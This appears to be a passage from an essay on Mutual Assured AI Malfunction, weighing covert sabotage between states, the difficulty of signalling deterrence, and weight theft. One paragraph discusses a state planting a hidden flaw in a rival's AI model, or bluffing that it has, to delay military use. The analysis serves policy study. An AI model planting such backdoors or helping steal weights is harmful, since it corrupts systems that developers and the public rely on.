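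Disguising sabotage as an accident conflicts with a requirement of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates. An attack that passes for bad luck avoids escalation but teaches the victim nothing about that readiness. A government can reconcile the two aims by announcing in general terms that it will sabotage dangerous projects and never admitting to a particular case, or by admitting the case privately to the rival's leaders. Soviet and American officials inferred each other's limits in Korea, but they could watch where the pilots flew, and disguised sabotage gives a rival no comparable evidence.

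The attacker may not know whether covert sabotage has worked unless it also has spies inside the project, so q stays uncertain, as it did after the missile strike. The attacker can try again with less risk because the attempts aren't public. But repeated attempts raise the chance of discovery, and the target may treat a discovered attack as a serious one. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

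One form of sabotage might delay a rival by creating doubt about its model. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The developer could tell the public that its systems were sound, but the US government might not dare to use the model for military work until somebody had checked it. China would gain time even if it was bluffing, and the United States would have no visible damage to avenge.

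Stealing a model's weights might offer an even quieter way out. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article counts such theft as a kind of attack under MAIM because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The thief can test the stolen model, so it knows more about what it has gained than it could learn from pictures of nine damaged roofs. The victim keeps its model and its data halls, and its public may never hear of the theft. But the theft narrows the gap only until the victim trains a better model, and a thief with far fewer chips could run fewer copies of the stolen one.
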